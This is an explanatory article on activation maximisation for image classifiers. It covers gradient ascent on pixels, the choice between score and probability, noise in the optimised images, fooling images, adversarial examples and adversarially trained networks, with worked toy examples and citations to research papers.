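# Activation maximisation: explaining classifiers by optimising their inputs

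## Classifiers, class scores and optimised inputs

Activation maximisation is a technique for studying a trained neural network by building an input for it. An analyst picks one output of the network, or one unit inside it (a neuron or channel whose activation is a single number), and keeps the network's weights fixed. The analyst then changes an image in small steps that increase the chosen number. The final image serves as a picture of what that output or unit responds to. When the aim is to look at the picture, researchers also call this feature visualisation. Most of the work concerns image classifiers, which sort photographs into a fixed list of classes such as "bell pepper" or "school bus".

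### From pixels to class scores

An image classifier is a function that takes the list of numbers making up a digital image and outputs one number per class, called a class score or logit. In a lecture on computer vision, Johnson (2022) uses colour images of 32 by 32 pixels and ten classes. Each pixel has three colour values, so the classifier takes 3,072 numbers and outputs ten scores. The scores have no fixed range and can be negative.

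The simplest classifier is linear. It multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the products and adds a constant. Johnson works through a four-pixel image with the values 56, 231, 24 and 2. The weights for the class "cat" are 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0, so the score before adding the constant is 11.2 − 115.5 + 2.4 + 4.0 = −97.9. This sum is negative only because the second pixel is bright and has a negative weight.

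A deep network stacks many layers of such sums, with a non-linear step between layers. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, trained one on 1.2 million photographs from the ImageNet collection, in 1,000 classes. Its first five layers were convolutional, meaning each applied the same small set of weights at every position in the image. The network as a whole is still a function from pixels to class scores.

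A last step, the softmax function, turns the scores into probabilities. Writing Sₖ for the score of class k, the probability of that class is

Pₖ = exp(Sₖ) / Σⱼ exp(Sⱼ)

where the sum runs over all classes. Scores of 5, 3 and 1 become probabilities of 86.7, 11.7 and 1.6 per cent. If the second and third scores drop to 1 and −1, the first class rises to 98 per cent although its own score has not moved. A class probability therefore depends on the competition as well as on the evidence for the class, which matters when an analyst chooses what to maximise.

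### Two gradients

Training sets the weights. For each labelled photograph, the training procedure computes a loss, a number that is large when the correct class has a low probability. It then computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, which describes how much the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. Backpropagation, the standard algorithm for this, computes the whole gradient in one backward pass through the layers. The procedure then adjusts each weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss and leaves the photographs unchanged.

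Activation maximisation swaps the roles. The weights stay as they are and the pixels move. The four-pixel cat makes the difference concrete. The derivative of the cat score with respect to the first weight is 56, the value of the first pixel. The derivative with respect to the first pixel is 0.2, the value of the first weight. Backpropagation delivers either one, and Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2019), in *Understanding Neural Networks via Feature Visualization*, a survey of the field, point out how closely the search for an image resembles ordinary training. In one formula, with θ for the fixed weights and x for the image:

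x* = argmaxₓ Sₖ(x; θ)

In words, x* is the image that gets the highest score for class k from this particular network.

For a linear classifier, the best image can be calculated directly, without a search. The analyst has to limit the overall magnitude of the pixel values, because otherwise scaling them up could raise the score for ever. Under that limit, the best image is proportional to the weights. For the toy cat, this is a pattern that is strong in the fourth pixel and negative in the second. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, note that the same is true of any unit in a network's first layer, where the optimal input is a copy of the unit's filter. Deeper in the network, this direct calculation isn't possible because the score is a complicated function of the pixels with many local peaks. The analyst instead starts from noise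 or a blank image, changes the pixels in small steps that raise the score, and accepts whichever local peak this leads to.

### A class in general, or one photograph

Analysts use activation maximisation to find out what a classifier responds to in general when it gives a high score for "dumbbell". The result depends on the network, the chosen class and how the analyst runs the search, and no particular photograph appears in the formula. A different family of methods explains why the classifier labelled one customer's photograph "dumbbell".

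Those methods produce attribution maps, which are heat maps showing which parts of an image contributed to a prediction. Simonyan and colleagues presented an early version, the saliency map, in the same paper as their optimised class images. Both use the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel. To make a saliency map, they compute this derivative for an existing photograph, discard the signs, keep the largest value across the three colour channels, and display the result. Bright spots are pixels where a small change would alter the score most. The method needs only one backward pass and leaves the photograph unchanged.

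In a linear classifier, the general explanation and the single-case explanation are the same. The derivative of the class score with respect to the pixels is the list of weights, so every photograph gets the same saliency map, which matches the optimised image apart from the missing signs. The two explanations differ only because deep networks are non-linear, so the gradient at one photograph of a dog can be very different from the gradient at another.

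People mostly use attribution maps to check a classifier's decisions. A correct label may rest on the object or on a shortcut in the background, and *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (2026) gives this as a main reason for wanting more than the label. The paper reviews one large family of maps, which trace a class score back to spatial feature maps inside the network. It covers their use from convolutional networks to recent transformers and general-purpose vision models.

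Gustav, Wolf and colleagues (2026), in *Class Visualizations and Activation Atlases for Enhancing Interpretability*, object that attribution is tied to single samples and does not reveal which tissue features define a class. They generated synthetic images by maximising the class scores of a transformer that sorts microscope images of colorectal tissue into nine types, then asked four pathologists to label both these and real scans. Agreement among the pathologists was 0.75 for the scans and 0.31 for the synthetic images, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The synthetic images were recognisable for some tissues but much harder to read than the scans. Gustav and colleagues advise against treating them as faithful reconstructions of how the model classifies images.

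An analyst with a general question could also collect the real photographs that score highest. This is easy and often informative, but a real photograph contains many things at once. Nguyen and colleagues observe that if a unit responds to a picture of a bird on a branch, it is unclear whether the bird or the branch is responsible. The collection may also lack the images that would settle the matter. *Feature Visualization* (2017), by Chris Olah and colleagues, argues that optimisation helps show what causes a response, because the search adds to the image only what raises the activation and leaves out what merely tends to accompany it in photographs. Olah and colleagues also acknowledge that real images cover the whole range from weak to strong responses, whereas a search usually returns a single extreme.

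### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists characterised cells by the inputs that strongly excite them, known as preferred stimuli, long before anyone did the same with artificial units. In 1958 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel were recording from the visual cortex of a cat, and its neurons had not responded to circular spots of light and dark. After several hours on one cell, they slid another dot into the instrument and the cell suddenly fired "like a machine gun", as Hubel recalled in a passage quoted in *The life of the cortical column*. Cells of this kind turned out to respond to edges and bars at particular orientations.

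That discovery depended partly on luck, because of a problem that researchers still face. *Higher visual areas act like domain-general filters* describes the problem as circular: researchers need the optimal stimulus to find out what a brain area encodes, but they need to know what it encodes to choose the stimulus. In an artificial network, an analyst can avoid this problem by starting with an image that barely excites a unit and using the gradient to compute which change would excite it more.

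Erhan and colleagues named the method in 2009. They worked with small networks trained without labels on 28-by-28-pixel handwritten digits and 12-by-12-pixel patches of natural images. For a given hidden unit, they searched for the input of fixed norm that activated it most. They ran the search from nine random starting points and were surprised that most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, since there could have been many local peaks.

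Simonyan and colleagues applied the idea to classifiers trained on ImageNet, where the analyst already knows from the labels which class each output stands for. They added a penalty on large pixel values and obtained images in which several aspects of a class appeared together.

The method reached a wide public in June 2015 through a Google blog post, *Inceptionism*. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka (2015) began with random noise and adjusted it towards "banana", which worked only once they required neighbouring pixels to be correlated, as they are in photographs. Their images for "dumbbell" included muscular arms, perhaps because the training images never showed a dumbbell without someone lifting it. They also started from ordinary photographs and amplified whatever a whole layer already responded to, so that a cloud that looked faintly like a bird became a detailed bird. This variant became famous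 as DeepDream. Two years later, *Feature Visualization* collected the objectives and techniques developed so far and distinguished feature visualisation from attribution, when some papers still used the first term for both.

The idea has since returned to neuroscience. In *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the firing of several hundred neurons in the visual cortex of macaques, then ran gradient ascent on these "digital twins" to find each neuron's most exciting input. They also searched for inputs that minimised firing, and found that many neurons had a second, distinct feature that pushed their firing below its resting rate. A search for the maximum alone would have missed this feature. A single preferred image doesn't always summarise a neuron's responses, either. *Neuronal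 tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* gives the example of a neuron that responds robustly to a centipede, a truck and a bridge.

### Classifiers that go on learning

All these networks had finished training before anyone examined them. Continual learning trains one model on a sequence of tasks, usually with little or no access to the earlier data. In its class-incremental form, each task adds new classes, and the model must learn to distinguish all the classes seen so far. *On Sequential Bayesian Inference for Continual Learning* describes a standard test that splits a collection of handwritten digits into pairs. The classifier first learns 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on up to 9. After the second round it should recognise all four digits, but a network trained only on the new pair quickly and almost completely forgets the old one, which is called catastrophic forgetting.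 The most common remedy is replay, which mixes stored or synthesised examples of the earlier digits into the training on later ones.

van de Ven, Tuytelaars and Tolias (2022), in *Three types of incremental learning*, measured how large the effect is. A network that saw all ten digits together classified 98.17 per cent of test images correctly. The same kind of network, trained on one pair after another with no protection, reached 19.89 per cent, about what it would score by getting the last two digits right and everything else wrong. Replay with 100 stored images per digit brought the figure up to 88.79 per cent.

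Accuracy figures of this sort can be ambiguous. Van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi (2024), in *Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting*, point out that a model with 0 per cent on the first task and 100 on the second has the same average as a model with the figures reversed, although the first has forgotten everything old and the second has learned nothing new. Separate figures for each task remove that ambiguity, but they don't show why a model fails on an old task. Suppose the classifier, after training on 2 and 3, labels every handwritten 0 as a 2. The weights that picked out a closed ring may have changed, so that the network no longer detects the shape. Or the network may detect the shape as well as before, but give 0 such a low score that a newer class always scores higher. The softmax step makes the second explanation a serious possibility, because each training step on a 2 pushes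 the score for 2 up and the scores for the other classes down, and without any zeros in the training data nothing pushes the score for 0 back up.

Some evidence suggests that the network retains more than the 19.89 per cent implies. In another version of the experiment, van de Ven and colleagues gave each pair of digits its own output units and told the network which pair a test image came from. Unprotected sequential training then reached 84.32 per cent. Guessing between two digits would give 50 per cent, and the training also differed, so this figure does not measure what the network that scored 19.89 per cent had retained. Still, sequential training seems to harm the ability to distinguish digits within a pair, such as 0 and 1, much less than the ability to distinguish digits from different pairs, such as 0 and 2.

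This is why analysts ask what a model has kept, as well as how many test images it now gets wrong. They often lack the old data, which may be private or deleted. But the updated network still has an output for 0, so an analyst who saved the weights before the update can maximise that score in both versions and compare the two images.

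## Choosing what to maximise and climbing the gradient

The search for such an image is a short loop. In it, x is the image and s(x) is the number the analyst wants to raise, such as the score of one class.

1. Choose a starting image, usually random noise or a uniform grey.
2. Run the image forward through the network and read off s(x).
3. Use backpropagation to compute ∇s(x), the gradient with respect to the pixels.
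4. Move the pixels a small distance uphill: x ← x + η∇s(x), where η is the step size.
5. If the new image breaks a limit on the pixel values, replace it with the nearest image that respects the limit. This step is a projection.
6. Go back to step 2, and stop when s has almost stopped rising or after a set number of rounds.

Researchers differ in how they choose the starting image, whether they constrain pixel values, and when they stop. Erhan and colleagues drew each starting pixel at random between 0 and 1. After every step they rescaled the image so that its norm, the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values, matched the average norm of the training images. They let individual pixels leave the range found in real digits because restricting them to it gave worse results. Simonyan and colleagues started from an image of zeros and added the average training photograph at the end,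 because their network had been trained on photographs with that average subtracted. *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization* (Zhu and Cangelosi, 2025) used 1,000 steps for every image. *Investigation of cardinality classification for bacterial colony counting using explainable artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a run that starts from noise and continues until the image settles.

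A toy classifier with two classes and two-pixel images shows the loop at work. Let a and b be the pixel values, and let the class scores be

z₁ = 2a + b and z₂ = 2a − b.

We allow only images on the unit circle, where a² + b² = 1. The gradient of z₁ is (2, 1) everywhere. From the starting image (0, 1), where z₁ is 1, a step of size 0.5 leads to (1, 1.5). Rescaling brings this back to the circle at (0.555, 0.832), where z₁ is 1.94. Two more rounds raise z₁ to 2.17 and then 2.22, and further rounds converge to (0.894, 0.447), where z₁ is 2.236.

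### What the climb arrives at

That end point is the weight vector (2, 1) divided by its length, √5. A short calculation shows why the best image for any linear score s(x) = w·x + c copies the weights. The product w·x equals ‖w‖ ‖x‖ cos θ, where θ is the angle between the weights and the image. If the norm of the image has to be ρ, only the angle is free, and the score is highest when the angle is zero:

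x* = ρ w / ‖w‖

Erhan and colleagues fixed the norm of the input, while Simonyan and colleagues maximised S(x) − λ‖x‖², where λ sets the strength of the penalty on large pixel values. For a linear score with weights w, the gradient of this expression is w − 2λx, which is zero at x = w/(2λ). This is the same picture that fixing the norm produces, except that λ sets its contrast.

Limiting each pixel separately produces a different image. The weights for the four-pixel cat were 0.2, −0.5, 0.1 and 2.0. If each pixel can range from 0 to 255, the best image sets every pixel with a positive weight to 255 and the other one to 0, giving 255, 0, 255, 255. This image no longer shows that the fourth pixel counts ten times as much as the first. So even for the simplest classifier, the image depends on the limits as well as the weights.

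In a deep network, the gradient changes from image to image. Simonyan and colleagues point out that the score is still approximately linear close to any image, with the gradient at that image as the weights. Each round of the loop therefore uses new weights. With their penalty, the climb can only stop at an image that satisfies ∇S(x*) = 2λx*, so the image is a rescaled copy of its own gradient. Unlike a linear score, which has one such image, a deep network can have many.

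Researchers call such a problem non-convex, and the starting image determines which peak the climb reaches. Suppose an image is a point (a, b) on the unit circle and a unit's activation is the larger of 2a and 1.5b, as if one part of the network detected a dog's face and another its profile. A climb in small steps from (0.8, 0.6) ends at (1, 0), where the activation is 2. A climb from (0.5, 0.87) ends at (0, 1), where the activation is 1.5 and every small step lowers it. The second image has a lower activation than the first, but it shows that the unit also responds to b.

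Erhan and colleagues were surprised to find that searches from nine random starts converged to the same pattern on patches of 12 by 12 pixels. On patches of 20 by 20 pixels, the searches no longer did so. The researchers suspected that the method had worked on the smaller images because those were simple to model. For ImageNet photographs, an analyst should expect several answers and can keep the one with the highest activation, as Erhan and colleagues did, or show them all.

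*Feature Visualization* shows how a single optimised image can give an incomplete view of a neuron. In its example, the image contained eyes and downward curves, which suggested that the neuron responded to the tops of dogs' heads. Olah and colleagues then optimised several images at once, with a reward for differences between them. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the neuron seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated it were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour.

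### Neurons, channels and directions

The loop works for any number the network computes. In a convolutional network, a layer's activations form a stack of grids called channels. Each channel records how strongly one small pattern is present at each position in the image. A single entry in a channel is a neuron. Maximising a neuron produces the pattern in one place, and maximising the sum or average over a whole channel tends to repeat it across the image. Olah and colleagues used channels for most of their pictures.

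Vision transformers have no such grids of filters. They cut an image into patches and represent each patch, or token, by a long list of numbers. Zhu and Cangelosi treated one position in that list as the counterpart of a channel and combined its values over all tokens. This let them run the same procedure on three convolutional networks and a transformer, ViT-B/16. When they maximised the score for "ladybug", all four networks produced red and black spots. The smallest, MobileNet, gave clusters of repeated ladybirds, while the transformer's images were more diffuse and lacked clear outlines. Zhu and Cangelosi attribute the difference to the transformer's use of information from the whole image at every layer. This explanation is plausible but untested, because they compared the images by eye and the networks also differed in size, from about 4 million to 86 million weights. All their images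 relied on constraints against noise. Miao and Matveev (2025) note in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models* that without such constraints, the search often gives images that look little like real ones.

A neuron may also be the wrong thing to picture. Olah and colleagues found one that responded to two types of animal face and to car bodies. The alternative is to combine neurons. If f(x) is the list of activations in a layer, an analyst can choose a list of weights v of the same length and maximise

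s(x) = v·f(x)

The list v is a direction in activation space. For a single neuron, v has a 1 in one place and zeros elsewhere, and for a channel it has equal weights at every position of one grid. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) maximises the summed activation of the neurons that contributed most to a prediction, so its v has several ones. Olah and colleagues added a neuron for black-and-white images to one for mosaics and got a black-and-white mosaic. A class score usually corresponds to a direction too, because the last layer of most classifiers computes a weighted sum of the activations before it. More recent work, such as *SALVE* (2025) and *Resolving superposition in AI for interpretability and cross-modal alignment in patient-neuronal images* (2026), takes its directions from sparse autoencoders, which are auxiliary networks that rewrite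 activations as a few active features.

Directions can also represent concepts that are not among the classifier's classes. Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, took a network trained on ImageNet and recorded its activations for 50 photographs with cars and 50 without. They trained a linear classifier, or probe, to tell the two sets of activations apart, and used its weights v as the "car" direction. To visualise this direction, they maximised v·f(x)/‖f(x)‖. Dividing by ‖f(x)‖ means the search favours activations that point the same way as v, whereas v·f(x) alone can rise just because all the activations grow.

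The optimised image for "car" contained stretches of road and vegetation. To find out how much the probe depended on these surroundings, Lysnæs-Larsen and colleagues collected car-free photographs that it had wrongly labelled as cars, and trained a second probe with them as the positive examples. Across 148 concepts, probes trained this way averaged 74 per cent accuracy at detecting the concept, although they had never been given an example of it. Ordinary probes averaged 81 per cent, and guessing would give 50. When the researchers removed the part of the "car" direction that the two probes shared, the road and vegetation became much fainter. The optimised image revealed a dependence on surroundings that accuracy alone would not have shown. However, the real photographs that best matched the direction also contained roads and buildings, so an analyst could have noticed the problem without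 optimisation.

### Score or probability

An analyst can visualise a class by maximising either its score or its probability. Simonyan and colleagues chose the score because the probability can rise when the scores of other classes fall. They also tried maximising the probability, but the images were less clear.

The two choices can give very different results in the toy classifier. With two classes, the probability of class 1 depends only on the difference between the scores, z₁ − z₂ = 2b, which is largest on the unit circle at b = 1.

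| What the analyst maximises | Image (a, b) | z₁ | z₂ | Probability of class 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score z₁ | (0.894, 0.447) | 2.236 | 1.342 | 0.71 |
| Probability of class 1 | (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 0.88 |

From the upper row to the lower one, the score for class 1 falls by more than half, but its probability rises because the score for class 2 falls further. Pixel a is evidence for both classes, while pixel b separates them. Pixel a therefore dominates the image with the highest score and is absent from the image with the highest probability.

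The same cancellation happens with any number of classes. Cai (2025), in *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, a paper on heat maps, works out how the gradient of a probability relates to the gradients of the scores. Applied to pixels, the relation is

∇P_c = P_c Σ P_k (∇S_c − ∇S_k)

where the sum runs over all classes k other than c. Whatever raises every score equally drops out of the differences. The formula also reveals a practical difficulty. If P_c is tiny, as it usually is for one class out of 1,000 at the start of a search, the whole gradient is tiny. If P_c is close to 1, all the other probabilities are close to 0 and the gradient vanishes again. Cai shows a photograph of an axolotl that a network classified with a probability above 1 − 10⁻¹⁵, where the heat map based on the probability failed to highlight the animal.

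Poor images from maximising probabilities may therefore have a second cause. Olah and colleagues suggest, as an alternative to the usual explanation, that the softmax step may simply be hard to optimise through. Maximising the logarithm of the probability can test this. The logarithm has its peaks in the same places but removes the factor P_c from the gradient, so any improvement must come from an easier climb. Olah and colleagues tried an equivalent trick and saw no noticeable difference. Tan (2024), in *DAM*, got a different result with a classifier of three-dimensional shapes, using a generative model to keep the shapes realistic. On a standard measure of distance from real shapes, where lower is better, maximising the score gave 0.049, the probability 0.011 and its logarithm 0.009. But the classifier assigned only 61.5 per cent of the shapes made with the logarithm to the intended class,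 against at least 99 per cent for the other two. The generative model also complicates the comparison, because changing the size of the classifier's gradient changes its influence relative to the generative model's. The difficulty of the climb probably matters in some settings, but it can't fully explain the poor images, because in the toy example the best images still differ when calculated exactly.

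Cai's remedy for heat maps is to add the score to the logarithm of the probability. In the toy example, maximising this sum gives an image of about (0.81, 0.59), with a score of 2.20 and a probability of 0.77. Compared with maximising the score alone, this lowers the score very slightly and raises the probability moderately.

The image with the highest score fits the phrase "what the class looks like to the model" better than the image with the highest probability. In ordinary speech, a description of what dogs look like includes fur and four legs, even though cats have both. The highest-scoring image keeps this shared evidence, while the highest-probability image is closer to a list of differences between dogs and everything else.

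However, a serious objection to the score is that adding the same function of the image to every class score leaves all the probabilities unchanged, as Srinivas and Fleuret (2020) observe in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*. Subtracting 4a from both toy scores gives −2a + b and −2a − b. The probabilities stay the same for every image, but the image with the highest score for class 1 is now (−0.894, 0.447), with the sign of the shared pixel reversed. Training can't determine which version is right, because the usual loss depends only on the probabilities.

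Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, altered an ImageNet classifier by adding the same term to every class score. The term depended only on activations in the top left corner of the image. The classifier's probabilities stayed the same, but heat maps computed from the scores highlighted that corner, whether the photograph showed a football or a dog. Heat maps computed from the probabilities did not change. Optimising a class image uses the same gradients, so it should be open to the same manipulation.

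Most classifiers have not been tampered with in this way, and their score gradients usually show recognisable structure. To explain this, Srinivas and Fleuret read the scores as an implicit model of the images in each class, in which the density of image x within class c is proportional to exp(S_c(x)). Maximising the score then finds the image with the highest density under that model. They hypothesised that gradients look meaningful when the model is close to the real distribution of photographs. When they trained networks to bring the two closer, the gradients became more structured, and pushing them apart had the opposite effect. On this reading the score image is a picture of the class, but Srinivas and Fleuret warn that it may be of limited use for explaining how the classifier tells classes apart, which is what the classifier learned to do.

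The score is therefore better for picturing a class, and the probability, or the difference between two scores, is better for explaining a decision. Comparing scores between networks needs more care. *Class-wise Contribution Estimation via Logit Maximization for Federated Learning* (2026) uses the score reached after a fixed number of steps to estimate how much each of several models, trained by separate parties on their own data, has learned about a class. The reasoning is that a model trained on hardly any examples of a class should not be able to reach a high score for it. But if all of a model's scores rose by the same amount, it would also appear to have learned more, even though its predictions had not changed. An update to the digit classifier could raise its score for 0 in the same way, so an analyst comparing that score before and after the update should also check how the scores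 for the other digits have changed.

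## Why an unconstrained search finds high scores without the object

Without constraints, gradient ascent almost always raises the score, but the resulting image almost never shows the object. In a typical case from their survey, Nguyen and colleagues started from random noise and raised the "bell pepper" score of CaffeNet, an ImageNet classifier. The network classified the result as a bell pepper, but people see only fine-grained noise in unnatural colours. Researchers call such detail high-frequency because the pixel values rise and fall many times over a short distance. According to *Feature Visualization*, carefully tuning the step size does not remove this noise. A longer search brings out some of what the unit detects, but the noise still dominates.

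### How small changes add up

Suppose a score is linear, s(x) = w·x + c, and the search may change each of the n pixel values by at most ε. The best it can do is raise every pixel with a positive weight by ε and lower every pixel with a negative weight by ε. The score then rises by

Δs = ε (|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|)

For the four-pixel cat, the absolute weights sum to 2.8, so changing each pixel by 1 can add at most 2.8 to the score. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If these run from 0 to 1 and the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing each value by 1/255, a single brightness step, can add 5.9 to the score. If the other scores don't change, that multiplies the odds of the class against any other by more than 350. Random changes of the same size mostly cancel out and typically move the score by about 0.015. The right combination is therefore very unlikely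 to arise by chance, but the gradient shows which way to change each value.

*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) made this argument and tested it on a linear classifier that separated handwritten 3s from 7s with an error rate of 1.6 per cent. Changing every pixel by 0.25, on a scale from 0 to 1, in the direction that most increased the classifier's loss raised the error rate to 99 per cent, although people could still read the digits. The pattern of changes did not look related to 3s or 7s.

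Goodfellow and colleagues think deep networks fail in the same way, because designers build them from nearly linear parts that are easy to train. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) found evidence against this account: a network's output bent more often along the line from an input to its altered version than along a random line. The sum above explains how invisible changes can have a large effect, but it does not fully describe how a deep network behaves.

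### Beyond the training data

Training can leave a classifier with weights that reward noise. Consider two-pixel images again, and suppose the second pixel, b, is 0 in every training image. The score is 2a + 3b, where the 3 is left over from the random initial weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to that weight is proportional to b, so it is always zero and training never corrects the weight. This does no harm on images like those in the training set, but a search for a high score moves in the direction (2, 3), which is mostly along b.

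In photographs, fine-grained patterns correspond roughly to b. Zhu and Cangelosi point out that natural images contain mostly low frequencies, whereas the gradient often has large high-frequency components.

A classifier can be confident about inputs unlike its training data even when no search has selected them. Goodfellow and colleagues fed 10,000 images of noise to a network trained on handwritten digits. The network gave some digit a probability above one half for 98.35 per cent of the images, and its average confidence on those was 92.8 per cent. A linear classifier passed the same threshold for 59.8 per cent of the images. A network of units that respond only near a stored point passed it for none, but such networks generalise poorly.

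Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how far the accepted region extends. They started from many random noise images and raised the log-probability of a class until its probability passed 0.9. Then they estimated the number of independent directions in which the resulting images varied. For a standard classifier of small photographs with 3,072 pixel values, the images varied in about 3,060 directions. Real photographs of one class varied in about 10 by the same measure. The starting noise already varied in every direction, so the search did not create this variety. The result means the search could reach high confidence from almost any noise while changing very little of it.

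### Patterns from the layers themselves

Some of the noise comes from the design of the network. Many convolutional layers have a stride of 2, meaning they move their filter two pixels at a time, so the output has half the width and height of the input. *Smooth Deep Saliency* (2024) gives the example of a 16-by-16 image and a two-by-two filter with weights 1, 1, 1 and −1. With a stride of 2, the filter covers each pixel once, so the gradient of the summed output is 1 for three pixels in every block of four and −1 for the other. This makes a regular grid whatever the image shows. *Model Stitching and Visualization* (2023) notes that with a one-by-one filter and a stride of 2, only a quarter of the positions receive any gradient.

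Max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small block, has a similar effect. In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023) traced gradients back through a ResNet-50, a widely used convolutional network, and found that the share of high frequencies jumped at each max-pooling step. An untrained copy showed a similar trend, so learning about the classes can't be the cause. Replacing max-pooling with averaging reduced the effect. After they removed the high frequencies from the gradient, it still predicted the network's response to small changes almost as well.

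### Fooling images and adversarial examples

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) introduced the term "fooling images" for images that people cannot recognise but a classifier assigns to a class with high confidence. They tested LeNet, a digit classifier with an error rate of 0.94 per cent, and AlexNet, an ImageNet classifier whose top answer was wrong for 42.6 per cent of photographs. They searched for fooling images using evolution and gradient ascent.

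An evolutionary search needs no gradient. It stores the best image found so far for every class, picks one at random, mutates it, and keeps the new version for any class where it scores higher than the current best. In one variant, each pixel mutates separately and the images look like television static. In another, a small network computes each pixel's colour from its position, which favours symmetrical, repeating patterns.

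For LeNet, both variants reached a median confidence of 99.99 per cent within 200 generations. AlexNet was harder to fool with static. After 20,000 generations the median confidence was 21.59 per cent, although 45 classes had images that scored 99 per cent or more. The patterned images reached a median of 88.11 per cent after 5,000 generations, similar to the figure for real photographs.

Nguyen and colleagues also used gradient ascent, starting from the average of the ImageNet photographs with a little noise added and adjusting the image until the class probability reached 99.99 per cent. Most of these images were unrecognisable too. A penalty on large pixel values made them easier to recognise but slightly lowered the confidence.

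The patterned images often contained a feature of their class. The "baseball" had red stitching on a white background, and the "starfish" had orange on the blue of water. In many images, deleting some copies of a repeated element lowered the confidence a little. Nguyen and colleagues conclude that an image needs only features that distinguish its class from the others to score highly, and that the range of possible images a classifier assigns to a class may be far larger than the range real examples occupy. Goodfellow and colleagues doubt that the geometric patterns matter, and attribute them to the search method. Using a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, they turned noise into a fooling image for a chosen class with a single gradient step in 75.3 per cent of attempts.

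Adding the fooling images to the training data as an extra class did not stop LeNet from being fooled, even after 15 rounds. For AlexNet, the median confidence in newly evolved images fell from 88.1 to 11.7 per cent. But the retrained AlexNet also put 45 of 70 recognisable pictures, drawn by the same kind of program, in the extra class, apparently because it had learned to detect the drawing style.

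Adversarial examples come from a different search. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, started from a photograph x that a network classified correctly and looked for the smallest change r that produced a chosen wrong label l:

minimise ‖r‖ subject to f(x + r) = l, with every pixel of x + r between 0 and 1

AlexNet gives an image the label with the highest score. Researchers changed photographs of various objects until AlexNet labelled all of them "ostrich". The average distortion was about 0.0065, less than two of the 255 brightness steps in an ordinary digital image.

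All three kinds of image can come from the same gradient step, but they differ in the following ways.

| | Usual starting image | Constraint | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation maximisation | Noise, grey or an average photograph | None, or limits that keep the image readable | To picture what a unit or class responds to |
| Fooling image | Noise or an average photograph | None that ties it to a real photograph | To show that high confidence does not require the object |
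| Adversarial example | A correctly classified photograph | The smallest possible change | To change the answer without a visible change |

Activation maximisation is hard to distinguish from making fooling images. Nguyen and colleagues had hoped their images would be recognisable, and called them fooling images because of how they turned out.

### A failed explanation or an accurate one

Many researchers treat a noisy class image as a failed explanation. Nguyen and colleagues argue in their survey that an image nobody can interpret explains little about what a unit is for. *Feature Visualization* describes the noise as a kind of cheating, because it activates neurons in ways that don't occur in real life. On this view, the analyst should constrain the search until the noise disappears.

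The opposing view is that nothing has gone wrong, because the analyst asked for an input with a high score and the search found one. The noise may even contain information about the class. *Ignition Phase* (2025) summarises an influential argument by Andrew Ilyas and colleagues that adversarial examples exploit features of real data that predict the class well but that people can't perceive. As evidence for this, *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes that researchers can train a working classifier on adversarial examples alone. Nguyen and colleagues also found that fooling images often transfer between networks. When they evolved patterned images on one AlexNet and showed them to another with different random starting weights, the two networks agreed on the top label for 64.4 per cent of the images. With 1,000 classes, the networks would rarely agree by chance, so both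 must have learned some of the same features from the data.

Both views are partly right. Transfer between networks is hard to explain if the patterns are accidents of one network, but the grids in an untrained ResNet-50 can't reflect knowledge about bell peppers. The noisy image is good evidence of what the classifier accepts, which matters to someone defending a face-recognition system against attack, but it is poor evidence of how the classifier sorts ordinary photographs, because they rarely contain such patterns at that strength. Removing the noise with a penalty can also hide features that the classifier uses.

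### Classifiers trained to resist small changes

Another option is to change the classifier instead of the search. In adversarial training, the training procedure looks for the most harmful small change to each photograph and then adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the altered photograph. In a formula, with L for the loss, y for the correct label and θ for the weights, it solves

min over θ of the average of [ max L(x + δ, y; θ) over all changes δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε ]

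Engstrom, Tsipras and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, trained ResNet-50 networks with and without this procedure, on ImageNet and on a simplified version with nine broad classes. They maximised single units in the layer before the class scores, without penalties. In the ordinary networks, the activations rose, but the images looked meaningless and often still resembled the starting image. In the robust networks, recognisable features such as stripes appeared. The same unit produced the same feature from different starting images, and that feature also appeared in the test photographs that activated the unit most.

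Engstrom and colleagues argue that a penalty makes it hard to tell what comes from the network and what comes from the penalty, and that robust networks avoid this problem. Robust networks do avoid it in the search, but someone still chose which changes the network should ignore during training, and they chose changes that people ignore. Engstrom and colleagues themselves describe this training as building a human prior into the features. Because the prior is now in the weights instead of the search, it also affects how the network classifies real photographs.

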